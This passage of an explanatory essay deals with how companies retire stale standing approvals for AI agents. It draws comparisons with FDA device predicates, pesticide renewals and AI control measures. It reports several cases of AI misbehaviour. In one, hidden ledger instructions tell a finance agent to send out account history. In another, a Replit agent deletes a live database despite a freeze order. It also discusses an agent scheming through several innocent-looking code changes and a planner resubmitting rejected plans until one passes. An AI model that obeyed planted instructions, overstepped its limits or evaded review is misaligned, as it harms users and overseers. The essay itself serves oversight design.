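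| 18 | Changing settings overnight on a second group of test servers | Nothing new, since the a fortiori rule required approval |
| 21 | Everything in Ruling 15, plus changing user accounts | Only the account changes |
| 24 | Restarting the test servers while an engineer approves each command | Nothing new, since Ruling 15 and Ruling 9 each required approval |

A careful reviewer would now retire Rulings 15 and 21, which let the agent work unattended on machines that hold keys to the live system. Ruling 18 is still sound because nobody has connected the second group of servers to anything, and so is Ruling 24, because an engineer sees every command before it runs.

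If the company retires only Ruling 12, almost nothing changes. Ruling 15 has the same favourable factors as Ruling 12 and one more against it, "restarts the servers". Let P be the plan in Ruling 12 and D the plan in Ruling 15, so that D⁺ = P⁺ and P⁻ ⊆ D⁻. For any plan Q that Ruling 12 used to cover,

D⁺ = P⁺ ⊆ Q⁺ and Q⁻ ⊆ P⁻ ⊆ D⁻,

so Ruling 15 requires approval of Q as well. The agent can carry on with its nightly changes by citing a different number.

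Ruling 18 creates the same problem even though it is sound. Its recorded factors match those of Ruling 12 exactly, so a planner can cite it for work on the main test servers. When reviewers confirm Ruling 18, they should add "no route to the live system" to its favourable factors. A plan for the main test servers lacks that factor, so Ruling 18 would no longer require reviewers to approve the plan.

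### Four policies for descendants

The company could leave the descendants alone, flag them with a warning, suspend them until somebody has checked them, or void them all.

| Policy | Rulings 15 and 21 (unsafe) | Rulings 18 and 24 (sound) | Work for reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | Stay in force | Stay in force | None |
| Flag | Stay in force until a reviewer reads the warning and acts | Stay in force | Four short checks, with no deadline |
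| Suspend until checked | Stop at once and don't return | Stop, then return after a check | Four short checks, which teams will want quickly |
| Void | End at once | End at once, and the teams must apply again | A full review of every plan that a team still wants |

It makes sense to leave later approvals in place if the reason for retiring the ruling they rest on doesn't affect them, as when a newer ruling has replaced Ruling 12 without changing its content.

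A flag costs little, but it has the weakness of NASA's overdue waivers. If nobody gets round to the check, the approval carries on.

Suspension stops the unsafe work immediately. The check can be short because the reviewer knows which premise failed. For Ruling 18, an engineer only has to confirm that the second group of servers is still isolated, which takes a few minutes.

Voiding suits cases with no single premise to check. If the reviewers of Ruling 12 turned out never to have read the plan, nobody could say which parts of their judgement the later rulings had borrowed, so it would be safer to decide each plan from scratch.

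The choice between a flag and a suspension depends on what each day of waiting costs. On the earlier figures, a stale Ruling 12 causes an expected loss of $400,000 a year, or about $1,100 a day. Suppose Ruling 15 would be as dangerous if it shared the flaw, and that stopping its work costs $300 a day. If p is the chance that it does share the flaw, suspension is cheaper when

p × 1,100 > 300,

which means when p is above about 27%. Half of the descendants in this graph share the flaw, so the company should suspend them. If a descendant only lets an agent format reports, a flag is enough.

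Reviewers should start with the rulings closest to the retired one. If they examine Ruling 15 in full and find good reasons to keep it, Ruling 21 is supported again and they can release it too. If they start with Ruling 21, they have to examine the restarts anyway, because the original reviewers of Ruling 21 looked only at the account changes.

### Approvals with a second justification

Ruling 24 can survive because Ruling 9 supports it without any help from Ruling 12. A program can work this out if each ruling lists its justifications separately. A justification here is a set of rulings, reviews and premises that together are enough for approval:

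- Ruling 21: {Ruling 15, the review of account changes}
- Ruling 24: {Ruling 15} or {Ruling 9}

A ruling keeps its support as long as everything in at least one of its sets still holds. When the company retires Ruling 12, Ruling 15 loses its support. Ruling 21 then has no complete set, while Ruling 24 still has {Ruling 9}. An ordinary list of citations isn't enough to work this out, because it doesn't show whether a ruling needed both of its precedents or could have relied on either. In the 1970s, AI researchers built programs called truth maintenance systems to track the support for a computer's conclusions in this way.

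The program also has to handle rulings that support each other in a circle. Suppose reviewers renewed Ruling 15 in month 8 and cited Ruling 21 as a further reason. Ruling 21 depends on Ruling 15, so each would still appear to have support after Ruling 12 is retired. To avoid counting this circular support, the program should start with the rulings that reviewers decided without relying on earlier ones, add the rulings that those support, and repeat until it finds no more. It would never reach Ruling 15 or Ruling 21.

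Two justifications may also depend on the same fact. If the reviewers of Ruling 9 had assumed that the test servers were isolated, Ruling 24 would have lost both justifications at once, even though Ruling 9 predates Ruling 12 and never cited it. The company should therefore follow the citations and also search for every ruling that lists the failed premise.

A team with a suspended approval will probably look for another ruling to support it. Reviewers should check that ruling as carefully as any other new citation.

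### Medical devices and their predicates

The best measurements of how approvals fare when they rest on earlier ones come from American medical devices. Nearly all of these devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, named after a section of federal law. A manufacturer must notify the FDA at least 90 days before it starts selling a device and show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, meaning a device already legally on the market.

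The FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023) sets out the test. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the FDA stated in 2014 that it asked for clinical data in fewer than 10% of these submissions. Most clearances therefore relied on the comparison and on tests that didn't involve patients.

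A predicate can be a device that was on sale before 28 May 1976, when Congress created the system, or one that the FDA has since moved out of its highest risk class. It can also be a device that was itself cleared through the 510(k) route, which is how chains of clearances form.

A chain of devices, each judged as safe as its predicate, can end with one less safe than the first, because tests can't detect very small differences. Suppose each new device could fail 5% more often than its predicate without anyone noticing. The newest predicate a device cites is 3.6 years old on average, so a chain from 1976 to 2026 might have about 14 links. If every device did fail 5% more often than its predicate, the last would fail almost twice as often as the first (1.05¹⁴ ≈ 1.98). Real chains will rarely be this bad, since many new devices improve on their predicates, but comparing a device only with its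 predicate wouldn't reveal the decline along the chain.

Small changes can also add up in a device that keeps its name. In 2023 the FDA was contacting makers of devices that had been on sale since before 1976. Shuren, then head of the agency's device centre, explained that four decades of changes might together require a new submission (Shuren (2023), in *FDA Continues to Take Steps to Strengthen the Premarket Notification [510(k)] Program*).

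Manufacturers may also use several predicates for one device, for instance to combine features from two products with the same intended use. The a fortiori rule doesn't allow this for AI plans, because a single earlier ruling has to support the whole plan. Otherwise, a planner could create a dangerous plan from two sound rulings by taking "nobody watching" from one about isolated servers and "may use live login keys" from one that required an engineer to watch.

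The law bars a device from serving as a predicate if the FDA has taken it off the market, or if a court has found it misbranded or adulterated. Most recalls don't trigger this bar because manufacturers usually start them voluntarily. Of the four policies, the law follows the one that leaves descendants alone. The bar applies only to new clearances, so devices that the FDA has already cleared by comparison with the barred one can stay on sale and become predicates themselves.

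A well-known example is ProteGen, a mesh sling for treating urinary incontinence. Boston Scientific recalled it in 1999 after reports of complications. By then the FDA had cleared another company's sling, TVT, by comparison with ProteGen, and TVT stayed on the market. Later clinical trials gave TVT evidence that didn't depend on ProteGen. Still, many patients have sued over injuries.

### The proposal to retire old predicates

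In 2018 the FDA was concerned that nearly 20% of 510(k) submissions relied on predicates more than ten years old. According to Ropes & Gray, the agency thought older predicates might not reflect modern technology or current knowledge of a device's benefits and risks. It proposed publishing a list of newly cleared devices that had relied on such predicates, hoping manufacturers would choose newer predicates.

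The list would have pressured manufacturers without retiring any predicates. The FDA also asked for views on making some older devices ineligible as predicates, but acknowledged that this might require new legal authority, according to the transcript of its webinar *CDRH's New Draft Guidances to Continue to Modernize the 510(k) Program* (2023).

Commenters on the proposal objected that a device's age is a poor guide to its quality. An older device may have years of data showing it is safe, or may still be the best treatment available. This is especially true of implants, where some problems take years to appear. The FDA accepted the point but noted that software is different, since a recently cleared program may have modern safety features, such as better protection against hackers. The agency never published the list.

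In September 2023 the agency issued draft guidance that judged predicates on their quality instead of their age alone. It recommends that manufacturers choose, where possible, a predicate that:

- the FDA cleared on the basis of well-established test methods;
- has performed as safely and as well as expected;
- has no unresolved safety problems related to its use or design;
- has had no recall related to its design.

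Ropes & Gray point out that the first recommendation may still favour newer devices, because older ones are less likely to have a public record of how their makers tested them. They also doubt that manufacturers can follow the second, because the FDA's public database of injuries and malfunctions contains incomplete and unverified reports. The agency warns against using it to compare devices.

The draft isn't binding, and a manufacturer may still use a flawed predicate if there is no better one. The FDA's webinar gave the example of a bone sonometer, a device for assessing bones, whose only possible predicate had been recalled for a design-related problem. The manufacturer could use that predicate, but should disclose that it found no alternative and describe the tests showing that the new device addresses the flaw. This resembles the short check for a suspended ruling, because the reviewer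 looks directly at what went wrong with the earlier approval.

Since 2019, manufacturers of some familiar types of device have been able to show that a new device meets performance criteria set by the FDA, instead of relying on an individual predicate. By September 2023, according to Shuren, the agency had published criteria for ten types, including bone screws. A company could similarly write one standard for its most common AI plans and test each plan against it. If the standard turned out to be wrong, the company could correct it in one place, though it would still have to recheck the plans that had passed.

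The 2023 guidance still appears to be a draft. In late 2025 the device maker Abbott and the industry group AdvaMed asked the FDA to withdraw it (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Commentors ask FDA to withdraw 510(k) and thermal effects guidances*). Abbott argued that the FDA was using guidance to add requirements to an established route, making the agency's expectations unpredictable. AdvaMed thought parts of the draft were inconsistent with the law.

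The FDA had already put the draft on its "Under Construction" list for the 2026 fiscal year, below two lists of guidance that it planned to publish sooner. The agency's news page, *CDRH New* (2026), listed neither a final version nor a withdrawal between late May and 24 September 2026. The FDA's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year are guidance on AI and surgical robots, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

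This is an unusually long wait. The FDA aims to finalise, withdraw, reissue or reopen 80% of its drafts within three years after comments close, which makes the target date for this one 6 December 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* shows that it did so for at least 90% of the drafts from every fiscal year between 2017 and 2022. A company can more freely change the rules of its own library, since it needs no new law to make old rulings ineligible. But it can expect similar complaints from teams whose plans depend on those rulings.

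### Devices with recalled predicates

Two studies in the same January 2023 issue of the medical journal *JAMA* tested whether a device's predicates help predict its own recall. In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) took all 156 devices from the 510(k) route that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the FDA's most serious recall category, for devices with a high probability of causing serious harm or death. The study traced each device's predicates and the later devices that used it as a predicate.

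The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of these devices, 56 of which (44%) had used a predicate with a Class I recall. Of all 156 devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 newer devices, and 50 of those 104 had at least one descendant with its own Class I recall. Devices whose predicates had Class I recalls had 6.4 times the risk of a later Class I recall compared with descendants of matched predicates (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

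Some of this difference may come from the type of device. A heart pump is more likely than a bandage to kill someone if it fails, so both the pump and its predicate are more likely to have Class I recalls. Between June and September 2026, the FDA listed several recalls, corrections and alerts for one manufacturer's heart pumps and their controllers. Matching reduces this problem but may not remove it, so a high recall rate among descendants doesn't prove that they inherited a particular flaw.

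Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, started with clearances instead of recalls. They used a program to extract the predicates from the public documents for 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018, then checked which devices had a Class I or less serious Class II recall by the end of 2020. There were 4,007 of these, or 11.4%. The researchers estimated how the chance of a recall varied with the predicates a device cited:

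| Feature of the predicates | Change in the chance of a recall | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more ongoing recalls, compared with none | +9.31 percentage points | 2.84 to 15.77 |
| One standard deviation more predicates | +1.25 points | 0.62 to 1.87 |
| One standard deviation more age in the newest predicate | −0.78 points | −1.29 to −0.30 |

Only about 280 devices (0.8%) cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls, which helps explain the wide interval in the first row. These recalls were already under way, so a reviewer could have known about them. With an increase of this size, the chance of a recall is about one in five, compared with about one in nine for devices whose predicates had no ongoing recalls.

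This supports checking descendants more than voiding them. Roughly four in five devices with heavily recalled predicates had no recall of their own by the end of 2020, and a policy of voiding all descendants would have removed those too. Neither study tested the effects of suspending or voiding descendants, and losing a useful device can harm patients.

In the second row, devices that cited more predicates tended to have more recalls, perhaps because manufacturers need several predicates when a device is complicated or doesn't closely resemble any one of them. A planner might cite as many precedents as it can find in case the company retires one. Reviewers shouldn't treat a long list of precedents as a sign of safety unless at least one of them is enough on its own.

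Checking descendants could also take a lot of work. The 104 recalled devices had about 2.5 direct descendants each. If every ruling in a library had that many, and no two shared a descendant, a retired ruling would have more than 60 descendants within four generations. Reviewers who decide four cases a day would need about three weeks to review them all fully, so they should use short checks of the failed premise wherever they can.

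### Why age predicted so little

In the study by Everhart and colleagues, devices whose newest predicate was older had slightly fewer recalls, contrary to the FDA's 2018 concern. Retiring predicates after ten years would have removed some with long safety records, while still allowing the use of a two-year-old predicate with three recalls.

But the result doesn't show that approvals become safer with age. Manufacturers probably cite recent predicates most often where technology is changing fast, and new technology may cause more recalls whatever its predicate. The old predicates that manufacturers still cite may also be the good ones, because doctors stopped buying the bad ones or their makers withdrew them.

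The older rulings in a library are more likely to be robust only if somebody removes the stale ones. Suppose a library starts with 50 robust rulings, which go stale at a rate of 0.05 a year, and 50 fragile ones, which go stale at a rate of 0.5 a year. After five years, 39 robust rulings and 4 fragile ones are still sound. If reviewers have removed every stale ruling, about 90% of those left are robust, so a ruling's age is evidence that it is robust. If they have removed none, the library still holds all 100 rulings, and 57 of them are stale.

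A more important difference between medical devices and AI agents is that agents can gain abilities. A hip implant from 1995 can do no more today than it could then, so 30 years of safe use is evidence about the same object. Nine months of safe nights under Ruling 12 is evidence only about the agent that worked on those nights. The device studies therefore give good reason to follow up known defects, but little reason to trust an old ruling that depends on what an agent can't do.

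The FDA is beginning to face a similar problem with devices that use generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on how to regulate them. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* reports that such devices could change over time as manufacturers alter the underlying model, its prompts or its safeguards. According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, including repeated benchmark tests. If one of these devices became a predicate, it might no longer match the version the FDA had cleared, so the maker of a newer device would need to specify which version it was comparing against. Planners who cite a ruling should likewise give both the ruling's number and the configuration it covered.

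## Comparing and combining the remedies

Suppose Ruling 12 becomes unsafe on day 100, either because the company installs an agent that can work all night or because engineers share the login keys. The nightly runs continue until something stops them. The table assumes that a review or test costs $2,000, as before, and that reviewers notice the problem when they look.

| Remedy | Unsafe days, stronger agent | Unsafe days, shared keys | Yearly cost | Who must act | If nobody acts |
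|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180-day sunset date | 80 | 80 | $4,000 for two renewals, plus any work held up | The team applies and a reviewer decides | The ruling lapses on day 180 |
| Re-review every 60 days | 20 | 20 | $12,000 for six reviews | Reviewers | The ruling stays in force |
| Capability ceiling | None, if the test measures the right ability | No limit | $600, if 40 rulings share a monthly test | Whoever tests each new model | The ruling doesn't cover an untested model, but survives any other change |
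| Overruling | Until somebody notices and acts | Until somebody notices and acts | Nothing until the company needs it | Someone who spots the problem and someone with authority to withdraw the ruling | The ruling stays in force |

At the earlier estimate of about $1,100 a day, 80 unsafe days have an expected loss of about $88,000, and 20 days about $22,000. The gap depends on when the change happens. If it happened on day 170, both schedules would leave ten unsafe days, because a review and the expiry both fall on day 180. Averaged over all possible dates of the change, the sunset date leaves 90 unsafe days and the review cycle leaves 30.

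A ceiling on ability has no limit in the third column because sharing keys doesn't change the agent's test results. The fuller version of Ruling 12 also required that the servers share no keys, but this condition helps only if a person or a program checks it.

If the company uses all four remedies, the exposure ends as soon as any one of them works:

E = min(E_sunset, E_review, E_ceiling, E_overruling).

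E is zero for the stronger agent and at most 20 days for the shared keys. The company can get most of this benefit by letting the ruling lapse every 60 days unless reviewers confirm it. This costs the same $12,000 as the review cycle, and a missed review ends the ruling on day 120 instead of leaving it in force. But remedies that rely on the same people can fail together, since reviewers who miss the keys once will probably miss them again.

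### Keeping no precedents

A company could also avoid stale rulings by never reusing them. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* describes a design from the internet company Cloudflare in which permission for one action doesn't carry over to the next. The system checks every action against the agent's identity, its task and the sensitive resources it has already touched.

In Silverlock's example, a finance agent compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers each night, using permissions that last ten minutes. Before the agent sees the report, the system cuts off its access to the processor and to vendor support. The agent then reads a ledger containing hidden instructions to send the account history to vendor support. The system blocks this, even though the agent was allowed to contact support when the task began.

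This design still contains standing approvals, because a person defines a template for each kind of task and every later run reuses it. A template that lets an agent change settings on the test servers would grant the same standing permission as Ruling 12. Silverlock suggests using activity logs to find permissions that many successful runs never needed, so that a policy owner can remove them. That search would miss Ruling 12, because the agent uses it every night. The tight limits would still help, because the network controls could block a connection to the live system even after engineers shared the keys, unless the connection bypassed those controls.

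*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes Google's version, which decides on each action separately, for both people and agents. To avoid delays, it also reuses earlier judgements, doing much of the reasoning in advance and storing the results. A stored conclusion that the test servers are isolated can go out of date just as a ruling can.

The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* goes further. Each approval covers one exact action, works once and expires after 15 minutes. Just before acting, the program checks that the facts the approver saw are still true. If a teacher approves publishing grades and one score then changes, the teacher has to approve the new version. Ruling 12 could hardly go out of date under these rules.

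Precedents were attractive because fresh decisions are expensive. A $2,000 review every night would cost $730,000 a year, more than the $400,000 that the company expects to lose by leaving Ruling 12 stale for a year. Quick approvals are cheaper but much less reliable. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of requests for individual actions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, which suggests that people consider plans more carefully, though they may reject many for reasons unrelated to safety.

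Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one approval request contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and an automated classifier caught 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

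If these rates applied to Ruling 12, hurried human approval would let through about 69 of the 80 unsafe nights before the sunset date, and the classifier would let through about 9. Both might do much worse, though, because the plan in Ruling 12 looks harmless. A classifier that misses the danger one night is also likely to miss it the next. Still, at $20 a night, fresh automated decisions would cost $7,300 a year, less than the 60-day review cycle.

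A company that stops using past approvals as precedents should still keep its refusals, because otherwise a planner could resubmit a rejected plan until a reviewer approves it. If a reviewer misses a dangerous plan 11% of the time, and each review is independent, a planner that submits it ten times has a 69% chance of getting it through. Claude Code limits repeated attempts by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. It also has a category of actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, that the classifier should never approve.

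### A three-month claim with conditions

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) combines several remedies in a safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write code for its robots. The safety case's main claim is that the agent, including any updates, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one casualty or a loss of more than $10 million, counted over the whole life of the products that contain the agent's code.

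The claim depends on a stated model version, set of permissions and scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools). A change to any of these triggers new tests. Until the updated agent passes, it can propose code but can't add it to the product. The team still gets some use from the agent, so the team has less reason to hide an update than if every update stopped all work.

RobotCorp must keep the claim current throughout the three months, rather than assume that nothing will change. The reason, given in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, is that test results for one version don't transfer to the next unless the developer controls and records each configuration.

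Barrett and colleagues also try to make the case depend less on what the agent can't do. It reuses DeepMind's argument that Gemini can't scheme, but they expect to remove that part from any later version. They put more weight on physical limits that the robot's software can't override, and on checks designed for an agent that writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer. One check examines all the agent's contributions together, in case the agent has spread something harmful over several changes that each look innocent.

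Suspending the agent does nothing about code that has already shipped in customers' robots. If RobotCorp confirms that the agent has been scheming, it traces everything the agent has contributed since the last verified version and pulls that work from every build until someone has rechecked it. It also audits every shipped version that contains the agent's work and, if a version fails, recalls the affected products or repairs them in the field. Harmful code could still pass the audit and get past the robot's physical limits, so the safety case includes this as a remaining risk.

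Withdrawing Ruling 12 similarly leaves in place the settings the agent changed during the 80 unsafe nights. Checking them would take an engineer about 53 hours, at the earlier rate of 40 minutes a night. RobotCorp's audit starts only after somebody confirms scheming, but a failed premise is reason enough to start an audit, since an agent can do damage without a hidden aim.

RobotCorp's conditions would catch a new model on day 100, but they might miss the shared keys, which don't change the model or the scaffold and may not appear in the list of permissions. A three-month claim starting on day 0 would come up for renewal on days 90 and 180, so the keys would again leave 80 unsafe days. The conditions should therefore also cover the agent's surroundings.

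Nobody has yet shown that this combination works. Most of the evidence in the safety case is still "to be gathered", and the figure of 1 in 10,000 is not fully justified. The case supports funding more safety work, but not deploying the agent.

### Why renewals become automatic

If 22% of rulings go stale in 180 days, as in the earlier estimate, a reviewer who renews everything will be right 78% of the time. Refusing a renewal stops work immediately, while the harm from a bad renewal may come much later or not at all. Each automatic renewal can therefore look reasonable.

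European pesticide rules show how late reviews can repeatedly postpone an expiry date. An approval lasts up to ten years and each renewal up to 15. If a review runs late, the European Commission can temporarily extend the old approval. By 2022 it had extended the approval of glyphosate four times, boscalid five times and dimoxystrobin six times. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Plant protection products* (2025), the EU's General Court held in November 2025 that the Commission may not grant extensions automatically or systematically. Each extension must last only as long as that review needs, and the Commission must check whether the manufacturer contributed to the delay, for instance by supplying inadequate data.

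The Commission has since proposed unlimited approvals for some pesticides, partly because of the backlog. The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* reports that member states would accept this only for low-risk substances. For most others, they want first approvals to last 15 years and later ones 25. The European Parliament has postponed its vote until 2027, according to Boursorama's *Pesticides : le vote sur les autorisations illimitées repoussé à 2027* (2026). Herbert Dorfmann, who is leading the Parliament's work on the law, argues that unlimited approvals would still be conditional, since regulators could withdraw one whenever new evidence revealed a risk.

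That would leave overruling as the main remedy, and it works only if somebody looks for the evidence. Under the present rules, the manufacturer must show again that its product is safe. UA.News' *EU may abolish regular pesticide reviews* gives the example of chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that the EU approved in 2006. A review concluded in 2019 that no safe level of exposure could be established, and the EU ordered chlorpyrifos withdrawn in January 2020. Without a scheduled review, a regulator would have had to decide to reopen the question.

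Cost and competition add to the pressure in AI. Some outside testers now get days instead of weeks to study a new model, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), while larger tests need more and more computing power. Developers grant access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists three weeks of testing by the evaluator METR for GPT-5 in August 2025 and two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. The evaluator SecureBio had eight days for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, though its work differs from METR's and may take less time.

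A developer that repeats every test may release its model later than a rival that relies on old results. If each company expects its rivals to reuse old results, each has a reason to do the same, even if all would prefer a slower pace. The external review of DeepMind's safety case warned that commercial pressure can override safety judgements unless someone has the authority to veto a release.

Pressure can also weaken the terms of an approval without ending it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of AI developers' safety frameworks. Of the commitments that changed, 75% became weaker or disappeared. Under Zhu's strict standard, the developers' own accounts did not identify 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. AI models did most of the coding and Zhu checked part of it, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A renewed Ruling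 12 should therefore come with a list of every condition that has changed, because a general explanation could easily leave out an important one.

### Designs that resist automatic renewal

A system fails closed if it refuses an action whenever it can't confirm the approval. The UT Austin lecture warns programmers never to treat a reviewer's unavailability as permission. In Silverlock's design, a timeout or a missing confirmation blocks the release of protected data. When a system fails closed, a missed review ends the approval, as it does with a sunset date.

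The refusal has to be enforced by software that the agent can't ignore. In July 2025 a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software companies, despite repeated instructions to freeze all changes. The agent had working credentials for the database, so the instructions were the only safeguard.

Failing closed stops good work along with bad, and people who lose too much work will look for a way around it. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. A company that fails closed therefore needs a quick way to get a new decision, and an emergency procedure that records who used it and why.

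Remedies that make the team using a ruling justify its renewal, such as sunset dates, save reviewers work. But that team has little reason to look for flaws in the ruling and may repeat its previous justification.

The FBI's surveillance applications show how this can happen. To keep watching someone in the United States under foreign intelligence law, the bureau must ask a court for renewal every 90 days, and its own policy requires agents to verify the old facts again. The US Justice Department's inspector general found that agents often didn't. *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Horowitz, 2020) reports that some agents verified only the new facts because they had already checked the others for the first application. They were using their earlier check as a precedent. In one case, errors in the first application passed into every renewal.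 The auditors had examined only two renewal files and hadn't judged whether the errors were serious.

An AI system can also write a convincing justification in seconds. Barrett and colleagues worry that such documents may look coherent when nobody at the company understands them. They propose that decision-makers show their understanding, for example by finding an error planted in the safety case, but they haven't yet tried these tests on anyone. For Ruling 12, the team could argue for renewal while an engineer from outside the team checks the old premises.

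A company can also limit how many rulings may stand at once. If reviewers can handle C reviews a year and each ruling needs one every T years, the library can hold at most

N = CT

rulings. With 1,000 reviews a year and a 60-day interval, N is 164, so a library of 500 rulings would have to lose about two-thirds of them. Once the library is full, a team that wants a new ruling has to give up an old one, which makes keeping a ruling costly even when nothing has gone wrong.

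A simple count would encourage teams to replace several narrow rulings with one broad one. Claude Code users already write very broad rules. By June 2026, 43% of active command-line users had a rule that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. Anthropic's automatic mode ignores these rules but keeps narrower ones. A count also gives the same weight to a ruling about formatting reports as to one about live servers, and could push safe, useful rulings out of the library.

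A better limit counts the reviews that the rulings need. If ruling i needs a review every Tᵢ years, the company keeps

Σ 1/Tᵢ ≤ C.

Ruling 12 would then get about six reviews a year, and a ruling on report formatting might get one every two years. Teams would still have an incentive to understate the risk of their own rulings, so the reviewers should set the intervals. There seems to be no published test of either kind of limit.

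### Choosing a remedy

The choice of remedy should start with the worst thing an approved plan could do. If the plan could kill someone or destroy something the company can't restore, no precedent should be enough to approve it. The UT Austin lecture recommends approval by two people for actions such as deleting data. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even with its classifier running. If the worst result is a badly formatted report, a sunset date a year or two away is enough.

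For plans between these extremes, the choice depends on how fast the premises change and whether anything can measure the change:

| Speed of change | A test or program can detect the change | Nothing can detect it reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Tie the ruling to that measure, with a distant sunset date | Set a sunset date and decide the case afresh before renewing |
| Fast or unpredictable | Check the premise just before each run, with a near sunset date | Keep no precedent and decide each plan afresh |

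A ruling belongs in the bottom row if its validity horizon is shorter than the shortest interval between reviews that the company can manage. Age alone is a poor guide to whether a ruling still holds, since the share of verdicts that had changed after the same delay ranged from 5.3% to 48.4% across the systems that Shraga and colleagues tested. A single expiry period for the whole library would therefore suit few of its rulings. For every ruling, somebody must have the authority to withdraw it the same day.

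Ruling 12 belongs in the bottom row, on the left. A $4 million breach would hurt the company without destroying it, and engineers may change the network at any time, but a program can check every evening for a route to the live system. The company should run that check before each job and test the agent at every upgrade. It should also let the ruling lapse after 60 days unless reviewers decide the case afresh, because the ruling may depend on a premise that nobody has written down. With these measures in place, if engineers share the keys on day 100, the servers will refuse that night's job.
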